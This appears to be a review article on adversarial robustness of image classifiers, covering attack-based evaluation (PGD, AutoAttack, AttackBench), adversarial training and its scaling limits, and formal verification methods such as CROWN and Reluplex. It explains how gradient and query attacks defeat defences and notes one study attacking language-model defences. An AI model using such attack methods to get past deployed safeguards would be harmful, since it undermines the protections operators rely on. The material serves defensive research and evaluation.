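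The attacks got past all 13 defences, but the sample was small and not random, so this does not show how many defences fail in general. Some defences also kept part of their protection, as the last three rows show. The finding is still hard to dismiss, because the researchers contacted the designers of all 13 defences, and those of 12 replied and confirmed the results. The faults have also persisted. *AUTO-ART*, a review by the independent researcher Talluri (2026), reports a 2025 finding by Kassis and colleagues that incorrect gradients and too few random draws had inflated the reported robustness of defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

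### AutoAttack and the limits of a fixed suite

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and time. Croce and Hein argued that the field also needed a test that anyone could run without tuning, since even designers who tried to follow published guidelines had evaluated their defences poorly. They developed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. Each starts with large steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled. One version uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a margin divided by a gap between the network's scores, so multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change the loss. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes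 an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking defeats the others. It queries the model up to 5,000 times per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference exceeded ten percentage points. The test took little compute and required no knowledge of how each defence worked, so these errors were avoidable.

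A suite of this kind gives only an upper bound on robustness, because it can miss adversarial examples. Suppose one attack fools a model on 40 of 100 images and a second fools it on 30, with 10 images in common. Judged by either attack alone, the model's robust accuracy would appear to be 60% or 70%, but together the attacks fool it on 60 images, so the true figure is at most 40%. Adding another attack can only lower this bound or leave it unchanged.

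Because the suite is fixed, designers can also build defences that stop it, even unintentionally, without being robust. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that for any attack, somebody can build a non-robust defence that blocks it. AutoAttack had already been tried on four of the 13 defences they attacked, and on two of these it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. It also can't be applied directly to detectors. They concluded that no automated tool can evaluate every defence. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, which is compatible with that conclusion.

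The public leaderboard RobustBench allows for the problem by listing the best known accuracy for each model beside the AutoAttack figure, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The two figures can differ. Talluri reports that an attack by Guo and colleagues outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### The same attack in different software

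Even a well-chosen attack can give misleading results if it is implemented badly. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the inventors' own code. It tested them on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, allowing at most 2,000 passes through the network per image.

Their score, called optimality, measures how close an attack comes to the best result any tested attack achieved. For each image, they record the smallest successful change found by any attack, and they treat these changes as the results of one combined attack. They then plot robust accuracy against ε for the combined attack and for each single attack, and compare the areas under the curves. An attack scores 100% if it matches the combined result on every image. No attack scored 100%, which supports Croce and Hein's decision to combine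 several attacks. The true optimum is unknown, so a high score only means that the other tested attacks did little better.

Different copies of the same attack scored very differently. On CIFAR-10, under a measure that adds up the changes to all pixels, the original code for Croce and Hein's automatic version of PGD scored 90.9%, while the copy in the library ART scored about 26%. ART restarted the attack five times by default instead of once, which used up the budget before the attack could try smaller changes. A larger budget might therefore narrow the gap. But on ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original code scored lower, at 39.1%, while the copy in another library, AdvLib, scored 97% with a different default loss.

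The researchers also found coding errors that made some attacks crash. A crash alerts the user, but an attack that runs normally and finds too few adversarial examples makes a weak model look strong, with no sign of the problem in the output. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that such misleading results could undermine certification, now that the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems.

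### What a credible evaluation contains

A credible evaluation starts with a claim that somebody else could refute. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy at ε = 0.031 under ℓ∞, against an attacker with full access to the model. The threat model shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's computing time, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not made the model more robust. The defence's designers should also release their code and trained weights. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Carlini, Athalye and seven others, reports that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences in their study as attacking them.

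Most of the evaluation should then consist of adaptive attacks on the complete defence, including any step that cleans or transforms the input. Tramèr and colleagues advise evaluators to keep these attacks simple, since it is easier to work out why a simple attack has failed. A higher loss must also always mean a stronger attack. The designers of one detector-based defence used a loss without this property. Their attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors at once, which wasted much of the permitted change to the input, because the attack needed to fool only one detector.

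The evaluator also has to show that the search has finished, by adding steps and random starts until the result stops changing, averaging over any randomness in the defence, and trying at least one attack that works on a different principle. The evaluator should count an image as safe only if every attack on it failed. Accuracy, plotted against ε, should fall to zero when the attacker may change the image without limit. If the designers later alter the defence, they need a new adaptive attack.

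An evaluation can follow such a list and still be unsound. The 2019 guide says its checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that there are probably completely ineffective defences that would pass every item. The evaluator still has to look for the weakest part of the defence, and designers have little incentive to find it in their own work.

### Refutation without proof

Attacks can never prove that a model is safe, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge, and better attacks do not change this. Tramèr and colleagues reduced one defence's accuracy to 37%. They argued that the true figure was probably close to this, because doubling the number of attack steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only about one more point. They added that their evaluation of such a defence would always be empirical.

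Defenders of this view reply that attacks can refute false claims with little computation, on models of any size. A step of PGD takes one pass forward through the network and one back, so 100 steps on one image need about as much computation as training on 100 images. Anyone with the computing power to train a model can therefore attack it. A successful attack is as easy to check as any other counterexample. Researchers can also attack systems that have no agreed perturbation ball, as they did in 2025 with 12 defences for language models. Proofs were much more limited when these standards took shape. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that defences with guarantees could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for large perturbations.

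Surviving attack is also some evidence of robustness. Adversarial training withstood the 2018 study, and two years later Croce and Hein still described it as one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard skilled people have tried to break the defence, and their time is the method's main expense. For a company choosing between two spam filters, an upper bound on robustness from a serious attempt may be enough, because some spam will get through either way. It is not enough for an engineer who must show that an aircraft's collision-avoidance network never gives a particular wrong command, since one input that every attack missed could cause a crash.

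## The view that networks can be trained to be robust

Adversarial training was one of the few defences to survive the attack studies of 2018 and 2020. Its supporters conclude that developers should make the network itself robust instead of adding protective components to a fragile one. Mądry's group at MIT gave this view its standard form, and Kolter's and Hein's groups have also worked on robust training.

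The case that networks can be trained to be robust rests mainly on results. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduces nearly all image models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. The best adversarially trained model for CIFAR-10 keeps about 74%. The measured gains have also lasted. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under its strongest attack. After years of better attacks, RobustBench lists the same model at 44.04%.

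### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the average loss on the training examples small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each example with the highest loss anywhere in its perturbation ball:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ].

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a training image and y for its true label. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the developer's. Training alternates between the two:

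1. For each image in a batch, the program keeps the weights fixed and runs a few steps of PGD from a random point in the ball. This gives an altered image x′ with a high loss.
2. It then keeps x′ fixed and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on x′, using the true label y.

If the attack alters a picture of a horse so that the network labels it "deer", the update raises the network's score for "horse" on the altered picture. Each update changes the network slightly, so the attack has to be run again for the next batch.

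The second step might not make progress, because changing the weights also changes which altered image is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that when the loss function is smooth and the maximisation is exact, the gradient at the worst point gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD only approximates the maximum. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, though, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

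If the inner search found the maximum, a small enough loss would guarantee that no permitted change fools the network on those examples. To see how far PGD falls short, the researchers ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, which fits the small drop from 45.8% to 44.04%. But an isolated point with a much higher loss could still exist.

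Robust training also needs a larger network. A simple boundary may separate two sets of points, but keeping a ball around each point on the correct side takes a more complicated boundary. When the researchers trained a very small digit classifier against PGD, it gave every image the same label, although the same network learned the task when trained without the attack.

### What the inner attack costs

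Adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about 7.7 times as much computation as ordinary training. Each batch needs ten forward and backward passes to build the adversarial examples and one more to update the weights, compared with one in ordinary training. The ratio is below eleven because an attack step takes less computation than an update. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, the backward pass in ordinary training takes about two, for a total of three. An attack step needs gradients only for the pixels and not for the weights, so its two passes together take about two units. Ten attack steps and an update therefore take about 23 units. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted 27 units, or nine times the ordinary amount, for a version that also processes the unaltered image.

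A developer can save most of this computation by attacking with a single step, but the network may then learn to resist only that attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one-step training at 8/255 produced CIFAR-10 networks with 84.89% accuracy on ordinary images and 0.00% under AutoAttack. A corrected one-step method reached 42.43%, close to what Mądry's group got with seven steps. The uncorrected method worked at 4/255, reaching 61.58%. Mądry and colleagues had suggested that small limits are easier because the loss is often nearly linear within them, so one step finds almost the same adversarial examples as many steps.

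The extra cost falls on training alone. The finished network runs as fast as any other network of its size.

### How the scores improved

The table shows some of the main advances on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ at 8/255, from RobustBench as of 2 April 2026. All the networks are WideResNets, a common design for image classifiers. The first number after the name is the depth in layers, and the second is the width relative to a basic version.

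| Year | Main change | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | No adversarial training | 28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | Mądry's method | 34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | 34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra images and a larger network | 70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | 70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
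| 2023 | 50 million images from better diffusion models | 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a better balance of model and data | 94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

TRADES changes what the network has to minimise. Its loss has two parts:

L(x, y) + β × (largest difference between the network's output on x and on x′),

where x′ ranges over the perturbation ball, and a standard measure of distance between probability distributions gives the difference. The first part rewards the correct label on the ordinary image. The second penalises any change in the output under attack, whatever the label. A developer can raise β to get more robustness at the expense of ordinary accuracy. TRADES scored nine points higher than Mądry's method with the same network design and gave up about two points of standard accuracy, although other training details may also have contributed.

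Larger networks helped too. One 2021 project trained three networks with the same 100 million synthetic images. The smallest, with 18 layers, reached 58.50% robust accuracy, the 28-10 network 63.38%, and the 70-16 network 66.10%. Extra data had an even larger effect in a 2020 comparison, where adding images to the standard training set raised the 70-16 design's score from 57.14% to 65.87%.

Adversarially trained networks need this much data partly because they overfit badly. In an experiment in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the hundredth pass through the training data and then fell. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but a diffusion model can generate millions more, so the network need not be trained on the same image hundreds of times.

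The top entry labels 93.68% of the 10,000 test images correctly before an attack and 73.71% during one. A rival model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its extra component reduced this to 73.10% and put it in second place. Progress on the leaderboard has also stopped for now. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July study of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, found none newer than 2024.

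Harder datasets leave more room for improvement. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best entry on RobustBench in April 2026 had 75.22% standard and 42.66% robust accuracy. For ImageNet, Bunzel reports 78.80% and 62.12%, but with a perturbation limit of 4/255, half that used for CIFAR. The ImageNet model shares a component with the second-placed CIFAR-10 model. Adapted attacks lowered the robust accuracy of the CIFAR versions by two to three points, so 62.12% may be slightly too high.

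### A scaling law and its ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, asked whether more computation would finish the job on CIFAR-10. They fitted a formula to the results of many training runs:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

L is the test loss, which combines ordinary and adversarial performance. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain if the network and data were unlimited. Since poor synthetic images limit what a network can learn, E and B depend on how closely the images resemble real ones.

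The researchers estimated most of the constants from eight network sizes and five amounts of data, then used three more image generators to estimate the effect of quality. The formula accurately predicted results for two generators that they had left out. It also implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more data with the same budget, scored 71.59% and beat the record by almost a percentage point.

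The long-range forecast was much less encouraging, with robust accuracy leveling off near 90% even given perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the 73.71% model. An extrapolation this long could easily be wrong, and it assumes current training methods, so a better method could change both the computation required and the maximum accuracy.

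To find out why there might be a ceiling, the researchers had three team members and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. The people labelled about 64% correctly on average. Assuming they would also have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted the picture. In 39% of these, most of the labellers and the network agreed that the attacked image showed a different object. The rest showed no clear object. So at 8/255 the perturbation ball around a CIFAR-10 picture can contain pictures of something else. A perfect score on this benchmark is therefore the wrong target, because a network that scored 100% would have to give some of these pictures a label that people would call wrong.

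Invalid images explain only some of the network's mistakes. When the researchers removed them, the network's accuracy rose to 79.49%, but the human labellers' rose to 96.46%, so the gap stayed at about 17 points. The human figures are rough. The three labellers belonged to the research team, and their own answers helped decide which images to remove, which raises their score on the rest. The attacks were aimed at the network, so the figures don't show how well people would resist attacks aimed at them.

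### Lower accuracy on ordinary images

The oldest objection is that robustness makes a network less accurate on ordinary inputs. The larger CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group used had 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Bunzel argues that papers on robust models usually hide this loss by leaving out the ordinary model. Where he could find a published accuracy for an ordinary model of exactly the same design, the average loss under ℓ∞ was about 8 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14 on CIFAR-100.

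The gap in accuracy is wider between the best models of each kind. In Bunzel's data, the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is 99.5% accurate, which means about 50 mistakes on 10,000 images, while the most robust one makes 632. The robust model is a poor choice for someone whose inputs nobody will tamper with.

Supporters can reply that standard and robust accuracy have risen together since 2018, and that combining networks recovers much of the loss. One such system on RobustBench mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. On CIFAR-100 it has 85.21% standard and 38.72% robust accuracy, which is ten points higher on ordinary images than the most robust entry and four points lower under attack. However, the user has to run both networks.

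In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues, including Mądry, proposed a reason for the trade-off. They argued that photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse. Ordinary training picks up any pattern that improves accuracy, including these, and an attacker can then exploit them. Robust training has to discard them, which lowers accuracy.

In the best-known experiment from "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers slightly altered pictures until a network mistook each one for another class, such as a dog for a cat, and relabelled the pictures to match the mistake. A new network trained only on these pictures did far better than chance at classifying ordinary photographs. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about the new classes. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models,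 since networks trained on similar data would learn the same fragile patterns.

The explanation probably covers only part of the problem. Preetum Nakkiran replied in the same year with adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful about ordinary images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) proposed a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned a probability of more than 90% to a label such as "cat". A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and the resulting images varied in about 3,060 independent directions. Photographs of a single class varied in only about ten. If the region that a network labels "cat" fills nearly all of the space of possible images, any picture of a dog will lie close to that region.

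Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions of this kind had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust ones accepted a vastly larger range of images than people would. The correlation doesn't show that shrinking the regions makes a network robust. It also doesn't rule out the fragile patterns as an explanation, because training on them could be part of why the regions are so large.

### Changes outside the training ball

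Adversarial training protects against the changes that the developer chose to train on. The digit classifier that Mądry's group trained at ε = 0.3 lost accuracy sharply just beyond that limit. It kept good accuracy against fairly large changes under the Euclidean measure, which it had not been trained on, but such transfer is unreliable. Talluri tested ten models under several distance measures and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points.

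The min-max objective allows any set of changes, so a developer can add rotations, stickers or a second distance measure to the inner attack. But each addition increases the computation the attack needs, and the developer has to think of it beforehand.

A more ambitious hope was that robust networks would categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with 1,008 pictures from an image generator. They designed each picture so that two robust ImageNet models would confidently choose different labels, then asked 60 people to choose between the two. Each of the study's four models agreed with the people only about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%).

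That result is less damaging than it sounds, because the two models always disagreed. Exactly one of them matched each human answer, so their average agreement with people had to be about 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

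## The view that robustness must be proved

A proof can rule out undiscovered adversarial examples within a set of inputs, which neither adversarial training nor testing with a strong attack can do. Because the proof covers every input in the set, it remains valid when somebody invents a better attack. Kaulen and colleagues call such guarantees essential for certifying safety-critical systems.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to avoid other aircraft. Its original design looks up the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and engineers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had previously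 tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also accepts infinitely many inputs between the tested ones. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a stated range of situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead.

Proofs also make measurements of robustness more precise. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues found an adversarial example within a limit of 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025, so the largest safe limit lies between the two. An attack alone could have shown only that it is below 0.05.

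### What a verifier has to decide

Let f be a network, X a set of inputs, and ψ a condition on the outputs. The verifier has to decide whether

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

In practice, the verifier looks for a counterexample, an input x in X for which ψ(f(x)) fails, and proves the property by showing that none exists. For local robustness, X is the perturbation ball, and ψ requires the true label's score to be higher than every other score. With ten labels, the verifier must show that nine score differences stay positive throughout the ball.

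A lecture in the University of Pennsylvania's *Verifying Robustness* (2024) describes a network as a program without loops. This removes one of the main difficulties of verifying ordinary software, where a person usually has to supply a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop. The difficulty with networks comes from their non-linear steps. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

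ReLU(y) = max(0, y).

A neuron of this kind is active if its input y is at least zero, and it then outputs y. If y is negative, the neuron is inactive and outputs zero. Without this switching, the whole network would be a single linear function, whose largest value would be easy to find.

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how the main methods work. Both inputs, x1 and x2, lie between −1 and 1, and

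y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = x1 − x2, z = ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2).

The task is to prove that z ≤ 2.5. This is true because the largest possible value of z is 2, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The first layer comes from *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026), which uses it to compare two ways of computing bounds.

### Bound propagation

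The simplest method computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every value in the network, layer by layer. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the limits are

l_y = W⁺ l_x + W⁻ u_x + b,
u_y = W⁺ u_x + W⁻ l_x + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. To get the largest output, the rule takes the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

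In the example, y1 and y2 each lie between −2 and 2. Each ReLU output therefore lies between 0 and 2, so z lies between 0 and 4. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that z ≤ 2.5. In fact, z can't equal 4, because y1 and y2 would both have to equal 2, and y1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 while y2 = 2 requires x2 = −1. The interval rule doesn't account for this conflict because it bounds y1 and y2 separately, and the resulting error grows quickly with network depth.

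Linear bound propagation avoids much of this error by keeping a formula for each limit instead of a number. The formula has to replace the ReLU with straight lines. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is undecided, meaning that it could be active or inactive, and

λ·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u/(u−l)·(y−l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from height 0 at y = l to height u at y = u. With l = −2 and u = 2, it gives ReLU(y) ≤ y/2 + 1. Therefore

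z ≤ (y1/2 + 1) + (y2/2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x2 terms cancel, so the bound falls from 4 to 3. It is still too high to prove the property.

CROWN, the method behind the verifier α,β-CROWN, carries out this calculation for networks with many layers. It starts from the output and substitutes backwards, one layer at a time, until the bound is a linear function of the inputs. The limit is the value of that function when each input is set to the worse end of its range. DeepPoly, from ETH Zurich, uses the same kind of bounds, and *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists the two as a single technique.

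α-CROWN improves the bounds by choosing λ separately for each undecided neuron. This doesn't help with z, because both neurons have positive weights in the output and the upper bound uses only the upper lines. But suppose the output were ReLU(y1) − ReLU(y2). An upper bound would then need the lower line for the second neuron. Choosing λ = 1 gives a bound of 3, while any λ up to 1/2 gives 2, which is the true maximum. α-CROWN searches for good values by following the gradient, as in training. Every λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search makes the result looser but never wrong.

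Other non-linear steps need their own bounds. One is softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities. Transformers, the networks behind language models, use it to decide how much each part of the input counts. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, showed how to find the exact minimum of a weighted sum of softmax outputs when the verifier has only an interval for each score. The minimum can be reached with every score at one end of its interval. K scores have 2^K such combinations, but after sorting the scores by their weight in the sum, the verifier needs to try only K + 1 combinations. In each, the scores with the smallest weights are at their upper ends and the rest are at their lower ends.

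They tested the method on small transformers that read digits. For a network that tells 0 from 1, at a limit of 0.03, the method raised the share of correctly classified digits that a CROWN-style verifier could certify from 20.3% to 77.8%. For a network that recognises all ten digits, the share at the same limit was only 1.2%.

### Propagating sets

Some tools track the shape formed by the possible values in a layer. In the example, the pairs (y1, y2) form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The interval rule replaces this diamond with the square around it, which includes the impossible point (2, 2).

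CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, shapes described by a centre plus a sum of terms, each with a coefficient that can vary from −1 to 1. The diamond is a zonotope with x1 and x2 as its varying coefficients. A ReLU bends the shape, so the result is generally no longer a zonotope, and the tool encloses it in a slightly larger one. For each undecided neuron here, the standard enclosure is

ReLU(y) = y/2 + 1/2 + e/2,

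where e is a new coefficient between −1 and 1 that covers the approximation error. Adding the two neurons gives z = x1 + 1 + e1/2 + e2/2, which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper limit is the same as with linear bounds, while the lower limit is worse, since z can't be negative.

nnenum and NNV use star sets, which also allow linear inequalities on the varying coefficients. A star set can represent exactly half of the diamond, so these tools can cut it along the line y1 = 0 and continue with two exact pieces. If a tool makes every such cut, it obtains the exact set of possible outputs. NNV can then construct the complete set of inputs that violate a property, which shows an engineer much more than a single counterexample would. But each cut can double the number of pieces, so nnenum starts with coarse shapes and uses more precise ones only where it needs them.

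### Splitting the problem into cases

Verifiers can use branch and bound to combine bounds that are quick to compute with exact reasoning. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier picks a neuron that could still be either active or inactive and treats the two states as separate cases. The neuron is linear within each case, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it. The verifier then computes new bounds for each case and splits again wherever they are still too loose.

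In the example, the verifier splits on the sign of y1. If y1 is negative, the first neuron outputs zero, so z = ReLU(y2), which is at most 2. That case is finished. If y1 is zero or positive, then

z = y1 + ReLU(y2) ≤ y1 + y2/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

This bound is still too high, so the verifier also splits on the sign of y2. The table shows the three final cases.

| Case | Value of z | Upper limit |
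|---|---|---|
| y1 < 0 | ReLU(y2) | 2 |
| y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ 0 | y1 + y2 = 2·x1 | 2 |
| y1 ≥ 0 and y2 < 0 | y1 = x1 + x2 | 2 |

Every permitted input belongs to one of these cases, so z never exceeds 2 and the property z ≤ 2.5 is proved.

A verifier can also split the input ranges. Narrower ranges give narrower limits for y1 and y2, which bring the upper lines closer to the ReLU. If x1 lies between −1 and 0, the linear bound on z is about 1.33. Between 0 and 0.5 it is 1.8, and between 0.5 and 1 it is 2.4, so splitting x1 into these three ranges also proves the property. Input splitting suits networks like those in ACAS Xu, which have five inputs, but a photograph has far too many. When Marabou divides a problem among several processors, it splits the input ranges by default only if the network has ten or fewer inputs.

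Branch and bound works better if the verifier uses the condition that defines each case. Suppose it needs an upper limit on 2·x1 + x2 in the case where y1 is negative. Over all permitted inputs, the limit is 3. In this case, however, x1 + x2 is negative, so subtracting a multiple of it can only raise the value:

2·x1 + x2 ≤ 2·x1 + x2 − β·(x1 + x2), for any β ≥ 0.

With β = 1, the right-hand side is x1, and the limit falls to 1. β-CROWN adds a term of this kind for every split and adjusts the β values together with the λ values. Without these terms, a verifier would have to solve a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, for each case to use the split conditions. β-CROWN needs only matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once.

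When NeuralSAT finds that a combination of neuron states cannot contain a counterexample, it records the combination and skips every later case that includes it. In the example, it could record that z cannot exceed 2.5 while both neurons are active. In a network with 30 undecided neurons, one record about two of them would rule out a quarter of the combinations.

### Soundness and completeness

A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, always answers either "proved" or "violated". The interval and linear methods are sound because their bounds always contain the true values, but they are not complete. For example, a verifier using only the linear bound of 3 has to answer "unknown" for both z ≤ 2.5, which is true, and z ≤ 1.9, which is false.

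Branch and bound can settle both questions. Once it has fixed every neuron as active or inactive, the output in each case is an exact linear function of the input. When both neurons are active, z = 2·x1, so the verifier finds that z = 2 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. This input is a real counterexample to z ≤ 1.9.

Random testing is an unsound verifier if it reports "proved" whenever every test passes. For example, the property z ≤ 1.9999 is false, but only about one permitted input in 40,000 violates it, so a tester who tried 1,000 random inputs would see no violation about 97.5% of the time.

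Even when a verification method is mathematically sound, a program that implements it can contain bugs or make rounding errors. Marabou can therefore write out a certificate for a separate program to check. For example, to refute z ≥ 2.5 in the case where both neurons are active, the certificate only needs to show that 2·x1 ≥ 2.5 contradicts x1 ≤ 1. A full certificate is a tree of cases in which every branch ends in a contradiction like this one. In 2024, Marabou could produce certificates with only some of its features, and not in its parallel mode.

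### Why the number of cases can explode

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. Two undecided neurons allow four combinations of states, although the example needed only three cases because one bound was good enough without a second split. Ten allow 1,024 combinations, and 30 allow more than a billion. Neurons that the bounds have shown to be always active or always inactive add no cases.

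A better algorithm probably can't avoid this growth for every network. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast algorithm for one would make it possible to solve all the others quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

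The argument starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about variables that can be true or false. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give this example:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

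A small network can compute how many clauses are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes "not a" as 1 − a, and "a or b or c" as

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

If all three values are 0, this gives 0. If one or more is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1. The network then adds up the results for all the clauses. In the example, setting B = C = 1 gives 3, so the whole formula is true, while setting every variable to 0 gives only 2. The output can therefore reach 3 exactly when the formula can be true. The construction works for any formula, so a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

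A gap remains, because a network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added neurons that were supposed to keep each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that this check accepts every value in between. Setting all the variables to 1/2 would then make every clause count as true, even in a formula that contradicts itself. They repaired the proof by requiring, for every input x,

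ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 = 0,

which holds only for x = 0 and x = 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it, but they hadn't shown that its numbers could be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are active, which leaves a linear program that a computer can solve quickly. So the theorem is true, although its first proof was faulty. The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs, since the problem can be solved quickly if their number stays below a fixed limit. The problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

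The theorem concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Katz and colleagues proved one property of such a network after 548,496 splits. Their program ran out of time on another.

### Solvers that postpone splitting

The direct way to give a network to a logic solver is to describe each ReLU as a choice between two linear rules. As *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains, the solver may then have to check 2^n linear problems for a network with n ReLUs. Reluplex, the algorithm that Katz and colleagues used on ACAS Xu, puts off these choices for as long as it can:

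1. It gives each neuron two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after it, and at first ignores the connection between them.
2. It uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to find values that satisfy all the linear equations and limits.
3. It looks for a neuron whose two values don't fit together and changes one of them to match the other. This may break a linear equation or limit, in which case it returns to the second step.
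4. If it has repaired the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into an active and an inactive case.

To prove z ≤ 2.5 in the example, Reluplex would search for an input with z ≥ 2.5. It might start with x1 = x2 = 0 and set both ReLU outputs to 1.25. These values add up to 2.5, but they don't match y1 and y2, which are both zero. Raising y1 and y2 to 1.25 would require x1 = 1.25, which is outside the permitted range. Because no counterexample exists, no repair can succeed, and the algorithm eventually splits the problem into cases and finds a contradiction in each one.

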